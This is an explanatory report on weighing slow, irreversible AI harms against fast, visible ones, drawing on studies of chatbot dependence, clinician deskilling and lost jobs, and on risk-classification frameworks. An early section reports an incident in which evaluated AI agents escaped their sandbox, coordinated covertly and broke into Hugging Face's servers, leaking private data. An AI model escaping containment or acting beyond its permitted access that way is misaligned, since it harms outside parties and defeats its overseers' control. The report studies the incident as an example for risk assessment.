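# Weighing slow, hard-to-reverse AI harms against fast, visible ones in deployment decisions

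## How quickly a harm appears and whether it can be undone

Risk assessment for AI systems means judging, before and during use, what harm a system may do and whether its benefits justify running it. This is easiest when a harm appears at once, has an obvious cause and can be undone. Many harms take months to appear, go unnoticed long after they appear, or can no longer be undone by the time anyone looks. Two recent cases lie near opposite ends of the range from fast, reversible harms to slow, irreversible ones.

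In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, meaning that they took actions on a computer by themselves, step after step, inside isolated virtual machines that were supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out through an internal service for installing software, traded discoveries on a message board they had improvised there, and went looking for ways to pass the test on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into its production systems and ran code on dozens of its servers. The outside evaluator's account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), puts the number of agents on the message board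 at about 1,200 and the number that joined the attack at about 700. This is an acute incident in a pure form: a harmful event with an identifiable time, place and victim. (The model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the harm came from internal use.)

The other case is a gradual loss of skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the first twelve months of an AI planning tool at a North American hospital system with five sites. The tool drafts radiation plans for cancer patients, and specialists check and adjust them. Planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better. Meanwhile, a dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the radiation dose, went from drafting three or four candidate plans by hand to often stopping at one or two. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said their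 manual planning was slower and less proficient than a year before. When the researchers asked a couple of them to plan a case without the tool, they could do it but took longer than they used to. A few self-reports and one informal exercise cannot show how large the loss was, but it is clear enough that the early months brought better figures and no errors, and that nobody could have named the day the harm happened.

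### Appearing and being noticed

Onset latency is the time between exposure to an AI system and the appearance of the harm. In the break-in it was about three days from the start of the tests on July 8. At the hospital it was roughly six months, when vague unease among the staff turned into noticeable declines.

Detection lag is the time between when a harm appears and when someone recognizes it as an effect of the system. People can notice a harm well before they trace it to its source. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, could only attribute the attack to autonomous agents running on an unknown model. According to its technical report, OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on its own side on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, so even this fast and conspicuous harm had a detection lag of nine days.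 One earlier sign was an improvised message board, which OpenAI's responders found after an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test could go on.

The two intervals can also differ by much more. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, recounts how a risk-prediction system at the Dutch tax authority wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. Families whose payments stopped felt the harm right away, but investigative journalists did not expose the system behind it until 2018.

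Cancer researchers have long made a similar distinction. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, a review of work on mobile phones and cancer, separates the induction period, from first exposure until cells turn malignant, from the latency period, from then until the disease causes symptoms or is diagnosed. In practice researchers can rarely tell the two apart, so they usually call the whole span "latency". The two delays are also easy to confuse with AI. If a complaint surfaces two years after a launch, the harm may have taken two years to form, or it may have formed in a month and gone unnoticed. Finding out which is useful because better monitoring shortens a detection lag but not onset latency, and even a very sensitive test will find nothing if it ends before the harm begins.

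*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why some harms go unrecognised for so long. First, a gradual shift in someone's confidence, unlike a dangerous answer, leaves no record that anyone can inspect. Second, causes are hard to separate. If a person grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, the isolation may have led them to use it, or both. Third, measuring a gradual harm requires choices about outcome, duration and baseline that a test of single answers does not. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a taxonomy of emotional harms from chatbots, adds that timescale affects whether the person harmed can perceive the harm at all. In a workshop discussion, for example, the hospital staff recalled near-misses that they had never before connected with fading skills.

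### Stopping is not repairing

Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost people can restore the state before the harm. It is easy to confuse with persistence, which is how long a harm lasts if nobody acts. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999), which proposes a way to classify natural and technological risks, distinguishes the two and gives reforestation and the cleaning of water as examples of possible restoration. A cleared hillside may stay bare for decades, but the harm is reversible if people can replant it. Likewise, a false debt in a government database will remain for years if left alone, but an official can cancel it in an afternoon.

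A deployment is withdrawable if someone can stop or recall the system itself. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have a copy, and the company has no practical way to get every copy back.

Being able to switch off a system does not mean being able to undo its harms, though people often assume it does. In the break-in, ending the test runs would have restored nothing at Hugging Face, which had to close the flaws the agents had used, rebuild the compromised machines, and revoke and replace credentials. Some of the damage could not be repaired even this way. OpenAI reports that some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The owner can delete the dataset, but not any copies strangers have made.

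Switching the tool off at the hospital would at first make matters worse. One dosimetrist told Ehsan and colleagues that she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without it. Her old speed would return only with practice, if at all. The problem is worse with some toxic chemicals. Cancers from asbestos or arsenic often take several decades to appear, even after exposure has ended, according to *Cancer and Environmental Xenobiotics*, a review of cancer-causing chemicals. When a product's harms are slow to appear, some may therefore emerge after it has been withdrawn.

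Some harms can also be repaired even when the release that caused them is permanent. For example, a developer cannot recall a published model that writes faulty code, but programmers can fix the code.

### Building up and spreading thin

Accumulative harm builds up through many uses or decisions, none of which has to be harmful on its own. Li and colleagues imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story until the person finds it hard to consider other explanations. The researchers offer this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it happens in every system. They also point out that counting small failures is not enough to measure accumulated harm, because details that a user shares for separate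 tasks can reveal much more once somebody combines them, and a later reply can correct an earlier mistake.

Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that single cases are hard to see or attribute. It differs from accumulative harm, which builds up over many uses. If a bad software update wastes two minutes for each of ten million users on a single afternoon, the harm is diffuse but not accumulative. A person who is slowly talked into distrust suffers an accumulative harm that is not diffuse, because it falls on one person.

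Accumulative harms are usually slow, but some develop within days. In early July, before the break-in, a sustained high volume of agent activity took down OpenAI's internal software service over a period of days, though no single request may have been enough to do so. A harm can also be both accumulative and acute, because a long build-up can end in a sudden event.

### Four combinations

Speed and reversibility combine in all four ways, at least on paper.

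| | Largely reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Agents overload an internal software service on July 4, 2026; OpenAI has rebuilt it by July 8 | A self-driving Uber kills a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 |
| **Slow** | An assistant stores a wrong assumption about a user and tilts its advice for months, until the user deletes the entry | AI-driven disruptions wear down institutions over years, until a shock brings on a collapse without recovery |

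The top row describes a real case. CSET attributes the death in Arizona to a model that struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the victim late. The harm happened within seconds and cannot be undone.

The bottom row is more speculative. The memory example extends a remark by Li and colleagues that a mistaken assumption can persist across sessions when an assistant has memory. Deleting the entry corrects later advice, but it doesn't undo decisions the user has already made based on the earlier advice. The collapse example comes from Kasirzadeh (2024). *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which are abrupt and large from the start, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political systems until a modest trigger makes them collapse. The accumulative path is a hypothesis, and nobody has observed one through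 to collapse.

The lower left cell, for harms that are slow to appear but reversible, deserves attention because discussions of AI often pair "slow" with "irreversible". A harm that takes a year to appear may still be quick to fix. Evidence is needed to place fading skills, which belong on the left if practice restores them with reasonable effort and further to the right if it does not.

### What there is to decide, and who decides

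A deployment decision is any choice about whether, how widely and under what limits people use an AI system. Release makes the system available to its intended users. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, for example from employees to a few thousand testers and then to the public, and reviews the results before each step. Restriction keeps the system running with fewer users, fewer functions or stricter safeguards. Withdrawal ends its use.

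Staged release works much better for some harms than for others, because it can only catch a harm whose onset latency and detection lag together fit within one stage. In the July break-in, they added up to twelve days, so a two-week stage would have been just long enough. A two-week stage for the hospital's planning tool would have shown little besides faster planning.

The developer usually decides first. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible and delayed some of its training runs. The organisations that adopt a system decide next. The planning tool was a commercial product from an outside firm, so the hospital decided whether to use it in the clinic, and its administrators had figures for speed but none for skill. Individual users make smaller decisions of the same kind. One member of staff, for example, had a personal rule to prepare at least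 one plan a week without the AI. Outsiders can also try to force a decision through the courts. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a suit over the break-in. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

### Probability times severity

The standard starting point for such decisions is a short formula:

risk = probability × severity

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) describes risk as a function of a harm's probability and severity. Kasirzadeh gives an example of multiplying the two. If a language model has a 1% chance of giving incorrect medical advice, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

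The formula has no explicit term for time. Suppose one piece of bad advice harms a patient by the next morning, another does so nine years later, and an assessor values both harms at $500,000. The formula gives $5,000 for both, although in the second case the model may have advised many more patients before anyone had reason to doubt it. It also has no term for whether money, or anything else, can restore the patient to his earlier condition.

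One reply is that the assessor should have entered a different severity. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, take roughly this view and treat reversibility and duration as attributes that change how severe a harm is. This keeps the formula and accounts for both attributes in its severity term. Klinke and Renn instead list persistency, irreversibility and delay as separate criteria alongside probability and damage. The OECD paper combines the two approaches. Its annex lists reversibility, recurrence (one-off or cumulative) and timeframe separately from severity, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* builds on that list. But the OECD paper's draft definition of a serious incident counts a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible", which makes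 reversibility part of the test for seriousness. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), notes diverse opinions on the severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability of AI harms. Two experts could agree on a harm's severity and probability but disagree about how time-sensitive or recoverable it is.

A risk assessment could score onset latency and reversibility separately or fold them into severity. A single score would let a decision-maker rank the break-in against the fading skill on one scale. Separate scores would preserve the information needed to decide how long to keep watching and whether it is safe to wait and see, but they would leave the ranking to judgement. Each added axis also multiplies the number of combinations to consider. Klinke and Renn began with eight criteria, found that some were tightly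 coupled in practice and that the full set of combinations was too large to use, and ended up with six classes of risk.

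## What studies have found about slow effects of AI use

An assessor can score a harm's onset latency only from studies that run long enough for the harm to appear, and its reversibility only from measurements taken after people stop using the system. Research on AI use now includes many studies that last about a month and a handful that cover a year or more, but very few that follow people after they stop using the AI.

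How much a study can show about causes depends on what it compares. A randomized trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups differ only by luck at the outset and researchers can attribute a later gap to the treatment. A before-and-after comparison measures the same people or the same workplace twice. It captures real use, but anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the season or the workload, could have produced the difference. A one-off survey can show that two things go together, such as loneliness and using AI for company, but not which led to the other. Slow harms are harder to study in randomized trials because few people will stick to an assigned routine for a year, so the longest studies tend to show the least about cause.

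### Dependence and wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large trial from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely than at the start, and they also socialized slightly less. Because everyone in the study had a chatbot, the researchers could not attribute either change to it. They mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

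The more worrying result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less social and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may well chat for longer, so the chatting may not have caused these outcomes. The randomly assigned comparisons gave small and mixed results. People assigned personal conversations ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, on a scale from 1 to 4, but 0.06 points less dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5.

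Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's character instead. They adjusted an open model's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking, ranging from warm and self-disclosing to formal and distant. In the study, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month. People who had used those versions were also more inclined to look for AI companionship in future.

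None of this measurably changed loneliness, social connection, anxiety or depression. The only effect on wellbeing came from the topic of conversation, with people who discussed emotional matters ending the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, so it matters that Kirk's team also looked at individuals. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one. This pattern is at best a surrogate outcome, a short-term measurement used to predict a long-term effect, because the trial was too short to show how many of these people became harmfully dependent.

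Shi and Fang (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report that daily five-minute conversations with AI about personal issues over 28 days lowered the preference for human support by 10.3% and raised the preference for AI by 11.6%. This should probably not count as independent confirmation of the MIT and OpenAI trial. The experiment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) has the same length, three kinds of topic and choice of text or two voices as that trial, so all three papers appear to draw on one set of participants. The participants were also choosing between AI and people in scenarios, which doesn't show that they called their friends less often.

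Other studies have found that AI companions reduce loneliness or have no effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. But loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because daily check-ins from researchers feel like attention. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. When the researchers followed up four weeks after the trial, they found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

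#### Taking the AI away

Most of these trials gave people a chatbot, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of taking it away in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants and randomly assigned each to do so for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked the sites. Among participants, 84% said they used AI most often for productivity rather than companionship.

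Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. The effect is small, about enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 46th percentile. People in that group also met more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot for. Two weeks after the study ended and everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change at either point.

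One reason for caution is that participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Someone who earns $80 for two weeks without AI may expect to feel more sociable. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, and only about 440 people answered the final survey. The study also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have missed the most dependent users.

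Even so, it is the most useful of these studies for judging reversibility. If everyday AI use had made these people lonelier, at least part of the effect went away within two weeks. Nobody had measured them before they first used ChatGPT, so we don't know how much of any original loss they recovered. The lasting gap is also hard to interpret, because the fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less than the others, but their usage logs showed no significant difference.

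Two of the findings may reflect slower effects. The group that gave up AI for fourteen days felt more competent and autonomous at the final survey, but not at the end of the fourteen days. Giving up AI also reduced loneliness more among people who had held an account for longer, but the reduction did not depend on how much time they spent using AI each day.

#### A year of use, and a survey

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. It surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 at the end. Heavy use at the start was linked to lower wellbeing a year later only indirectly. People who began as heavy users tended to remain so, and those who were heavy users at the end had slightly lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person.

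Current use, time with other people and later wellbeing were all measured in the same final survey. A person whose friendships had collapsed that year for reasons unrelated to AI would show the same pattern. The 63% dropout adds to the doubt, though much of it came from people leaving the recruitment platform, and the researchers corrected for it statistically. By the end, 108 of the returning participants had quit chatbots. Their answers could have shown whether wellbeing recovers after quitting, but the main analysis just counted their use as zero.

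The largest sample shows the least about cause. As Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, the polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say plainly that they cannot tell which came first, or whether something else explains both. (Companies' own counts, such as OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance and Anthropic's on disempowering conversations, have a similar limit: they show how common a pattern is among users, and not what brought it about.)

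### Skills

Colonoscopy is a good setting for studying whether doctors lose skill when they use AI, because hospitals already track the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the camera image. If doctors come to rely on the marks, their detection rate without the tool should fall.

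In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, with a confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The Hospitalist reports that once the tool had arrived, examinations were randomly assigned to use it or not, so doctors are unlikely to have changed the mix of remaining examinations by saving the AI for difficult or easy patients.

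However, the timing of the AI's introduction was not randomised, so anything else that changed at the four centres that winter could have contributed to the result. The study also covered only 19 doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, classes such evidence as a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but does not settle it.

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

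| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced doctors (7)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors (6)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors' results look better in the last column than in the first, but that difference disappears once the researchers adjust for the patients they saw. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%. The Norwegian trial was precise enough to make a lasting drop of that size unlikely in either group, but a smaller one is still possible.

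Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations when researchers measured them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who switches back and forth may search less carefully on the days without the tool, then search carefully again after a period with no tool at all. In that case the harm would be real but reversible, and it would last as long as hospitals used AI in only part of their work.

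The experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skill only because they never relied on the tool. They found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and some found its alert sound disturbing. The trial's phases also ran in a fixed order, so ordinary learning over many months could have masked a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Three of those doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase. The same problem with learning affects a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. Detection without AI held up over three years, but doctors tend to improve over that time anyway.

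#### Skills that never form

Doctors in these studies already knew how to do the work, but someone who learns a task with AI may never acquire the skill. Bastani and colleagues tested this in a classic experiment at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). They used GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old, and assigned nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when those students then sat an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than the group with only books and notes. Students with the hint-giving version improved even more in practice and did about as well as the book group in the exam.

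The experiment shows a causal effect that depends heavily on the AI tool's design. It covered only four sessions, and each exam came right after the practice, so it cannot show whether the students caught up later.

Adults with some expertise can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) of Anthropic had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to rule out chance. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. This, too, is a trial and shows cause, but a low quiz score after a single session is a poor guide to what somebody will know after a year on the job, when they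 have had to fix their own mistakes many times.

Some evidence points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors and did not assign them at random, so the result may simply reflect differences between them. Still, it could plausibly differ from the classroom result because a tool that points at a polyp leaves the trainee to look at it and learn what polyps look like, while a chatbot that gives a finished solution leaves much less to practise.

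### Work

There are no trials of AI's effect on jobs across the economy, because researchers can't randomly assign AI use on that scale. The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP data on millions of American workers. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Employment of older workers in the same highly exposed occupations held steady or grew.

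The main rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom. The economists partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a company's general troubles would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. They also found that the declines were concentrated in work that AI tends to automate, with no such pattern in work where it mostly assists. AI is therefore a credible cause, but firms may have cut junior staff in exposed occupations for another reason at the same time. The records also cannot show whether hiring would recover if firms used less AI.

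A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US attributes missing white-collar jobs in the United States to people never being hired. These losses are harder to detect than layoffs, which happen on a known date to people who know they have lost their jobs. If a firm that usually hires twenty junior analysts a year hires only twelve because AI now does some of their work, eight people miss out on a job. Neither they nor the firm could say who those eight are, because the firm never advertised the posts. Some will have found other work, and others will have blamed their rejections on a crowded market or a weak application.

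The harm to employment is diffuse, with no incident to enter in a database of AI incidents and nobody to complain to a regulator. It shows up only as a gap between the number of people in work and the number there would have been otherwise, which is always an estimate. An economist who starts the trend line in the middle of a hiring boom will find more missing jobs than one who starts it before the boom. Even an accurate count of missing jobs would not show that AI was the reason.

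### Which slow harms have support

The table sets out what the main studies can show about cause and recovery.

| Study | Design and length | Does it show cause? | Did it test recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Trial, 28 days | For topic and voice, but not for amount of use | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Trial, four weeks | Yes, for attachment | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Trial of giving up AI, two weeks plus a survey two weeks later | Yes, for loneliness, with uneven dropout | Yes, in part |
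| Zhang and colleagues | Two surveys, a year apart | No | No |
| Gallup | One survey | No | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before and after, three months each | Suggestive | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Before, during and after, with each doctor followed for many months | Partly, since the order was fixed | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues | Trial, four sessions | Yes | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | Trial, one session | Yes | No |
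| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records, from late 2022 | Suggestive | No |

Several of these effects appeared quickly. The Polish detection rate fell within three months, and loneliness changed within two weeks of giving up AI. Some harms that people call slow may start quickly but go unnoticed for a long time because nobody is measuring them. But trials this short would miss any larger harms that take years to form.

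The best-supported claim is that people who let AI do the work while they are learning know less when tested without it soon afterwards. Trials also support the claim that chatbots built to seek a relationship increase attachment within a month. The evidence that ordinary AI use makes people lonelier comes mainly from one trial, and the effect is small and at least partly reversible. The evidence that experienced professionals are losing skills and that young people are missing out on jobs is good enough to justify monitoring, but it doesn't establish the cause. The same is true of the evidence from dosimetrists who felt slower after nine months with a planning tool.

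The more serious versions of these claims remain conjecture. They include lasting damage to mental health in the general population, lost skills that don't return with renewed practice, whole careers set back by a missed first job, and institutions that decay as more of their decisions pass through AI. No study here followed people long enough after they stopped using AI to test the claims about individuals, and none measured institutions.

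## Scoring delay and reversibility together or apart

Assessors usually have to score a slow harm before anyone has measured how late it appears or how well people recover from it. Some scales have separate ratings for delay and reversibility, some combine them into a single level, and several leave delay out. The two are worth scoring separately, mainly because how much an extra month's delay matters depends on how much of the harm people can still repair.

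### Six classes of risk

Klinke and Renn based their criteria on work by the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which used them to sort 21 global risks. Their "delay effect" is onset latency, the time between a triggering event and the damage. They have no criterion for detection lag.

Persistence and irreversibility help determine whether an assessor can use the usual formula for risk, probability times damage. Klinke and Renn consider it good enough in a "normal area" of risk, where scientists understand the hazard well, the potential for catastrophe is low, and the consequences are reversible and neither lasting nor widespread. In that area, regulators can weigh risks against benefits as usual. Outside it, Klinke and Renn consider such balancing inadequate because nobody can rule out large unpleasant surprises. An irreversible harm may therefore require a different method of decision,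 not just a higher severity score.

They then sort risks into six classes named after figures from Greek myth.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Other mark | Example | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Damocles** | Low | High | None | Nuclear plants, dams | Reduce the potential for disaster |
| **Cyclops** | Uncertain | High | None | Earthquakes | Find out the probability |
| **Pythia** | Uncertain | Uncertain | None | Mad cow disease | Take precautions |
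| **Pandora** | Uncertain | Uncertain | Persistent, widespread and irreversible | Long-lived pollutants | Develop substitutes |
| **Cassandra** | High | High | Long delay | Climate change | Strengthen long-term responsibility |
| **Medusa** | Low | Low | Public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Build confidence |

Klinke and Renn name one class of risk after Cassandra, the Trojan prophetess whose correct warnings nobody believed. In this class, experts know that serious damage is likely, and regulators would certainly step in if it were going to happen soon. The long delay gives a false impression of safety, and people use the hope of a later remedy as an excuse to do nothing. Klinke and Renn also blame short election periods, which give politicians little reason to deal with distant hazards. They recommend codes of conduct, funds to pay for later damage and a say for the people affected,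 while regulators keep reducing the risk through substitutes and limits on exposure.

Pandora's class covers damage that people probably can't compensate for. Because its size and probability are also uncertain, waiting for better estimates is dangerous. The priorities are to replace the source of the risk and to limit where, when and how much of it people release, or to ban it.

An invented example in the same paper combines delay and irreversibility. A company sells a persistent chemical worldwide, and there are good reasons to suspect that its effects are irreversible. If research confirms the suspicion, regulators should urgently replace or ban the chemical. But if the effects come long after exposure, a ban would have little direct influence on the damage. The chemical then moves from Pandora's class towards Cassandra's, even though its effects are just as irreversible.

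AI harms fit this scheme awkwardly. The Cassandra class covers harms whose probability and size are known, which is not true of fading professional skill. That harm would probably count as a Pythia risk, so its delay would not affect the choice of response. A well-understood accident that kills people would count as a Damocles risk, where irreversibility is "not decisive". Klinke and Renn start with delay and irreversibility as separate criteria, but their classes use them only in certain combinations.

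The scheme does suit AI well in one way, because it classifies risks rather than whole technologies. Gradual climate change is a Cassandra risk, while sudden, self-reinforcing warming is a Pythia risk. An AI assistant that both leaks data and weakens its users' skills likewise needs two entries.

### A single ladder

The Canadian government takes nearly the opposite approach. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* governs systems that make or support the federal government's decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. In its 2023 text, the directive has four impact levels, and each pairs reversibility with duration:

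| Level | Impact | Typical effects |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| **II** | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term |
| **III** | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| **IV** | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

This wording has no obvious place for a false debt that stays on file because nobody complains. Such a debt is reversible, as at Level I, but also ongoing, as at Level III. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, would have linked the attributes even more closely, with Level III covering impacts that are high, difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing.

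Departments determine a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, not by choosing from these descriptions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. The May 2026 edition has 65 risk questions worth at most 169 points, and each level covers about a quarter of that range. An earlier edition described reversibility and expected duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels. The current one treats them as two factors among several, alongside the system's context and the riskiness of its data.

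Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows the arithmetic for a model that sorts a backlog of unemployment-benefit recalculations so that the department can close those unlikely to change anyone's payment. Using an older version of the questionnaire, the department answered that the effects were reversible and most likely brief, and each answer added one point. The total of 30 points put the system at Level I. Connecting the system to other IT systems added four points, twice as many as those two answers together.

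Suppose the harshest answers on reversibility and duration were each worth four points. Changing both answers to the harshest would raise the total from 30 to 36, or from 18% to 21% of the current maximum of 169. Level I, the lowest level, runs up to 25%, so a system with permanent effects could stay there if its other answers were mild, even though the directive associates permanent effects with the highest level.

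In the department's worst case, the model wrongly marks a claim as "no change" when the claimant should receive more money. Officials can correct the error if they notice it. They spot-check a random sample of claims and recalculate when a client inquires, but someone who doesn't know about the underpayment has little reason to ask. The harm is therefore reversible but may go undetected for a long time. None of the form's 52 impact questions covers the time before effects begin or the time until someone detects them. The department's explanation of its answers on reversibility and duration only describes how the model will shrink the backlog.

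Unknown answers are a more serious problem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so ignorance lowers the score, whereas Klinke and Renn treat it as a reason for precaution. Departments first complete the form at the beginning of the design phase, when they are least likely to know how long effects will last or whether anyone can undo them. They complete it again before the system goes into use, but a slow harm will not have appeared by then either. Later reviews could correct a score that is too low, but the guide suggests more frequent reviews for Levels III and IV, so a system scored too low may also wait longer for its next review.

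Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, higher levels require more of the same kinds of safeguard. Independent experts must review systems from Level II upwards, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and the Treasury Board must approve Level IV systems. Departments must monitor outcomes at every level, but the levels don't require them to monitor for longer because a harm is slow, or to prepare a way to repair it because it is hard to reverse.

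### Reversibility without delay

Human-rights practice treats reversibility as a separate criterion. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), the main international standard for companies, define the severity of a harm by its scale, scope and "irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is the limits on restoring them to a position at least equivalent to their earlier one. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA methodology (2024), a guide for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, uses scale, scope and reversibility together with probability.

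Neither framework includes onset latency in severity. Under the UN principles, though, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that a late response would make irremediable. A wrongful deportation order, for instance, is much easier to correct before the plane leaves. Onset latency doesn't determine how much time is left for repair, so a harm that takes years to appear may still leave only a few days to act.

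*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) considers both speed and reversibility but combines them before scoring. It measures bias in language models across nine uses, such as medical decisions and translation, and weights each use by how much harm bias would do there. The researchers assign each use to a tier based on whether people can easily correct the harm, whether it falls on vulnerable groups, and whether it is immediate or cumulative. Severe uses get a weight of 3, moderate ones 2 and mild ones 1.

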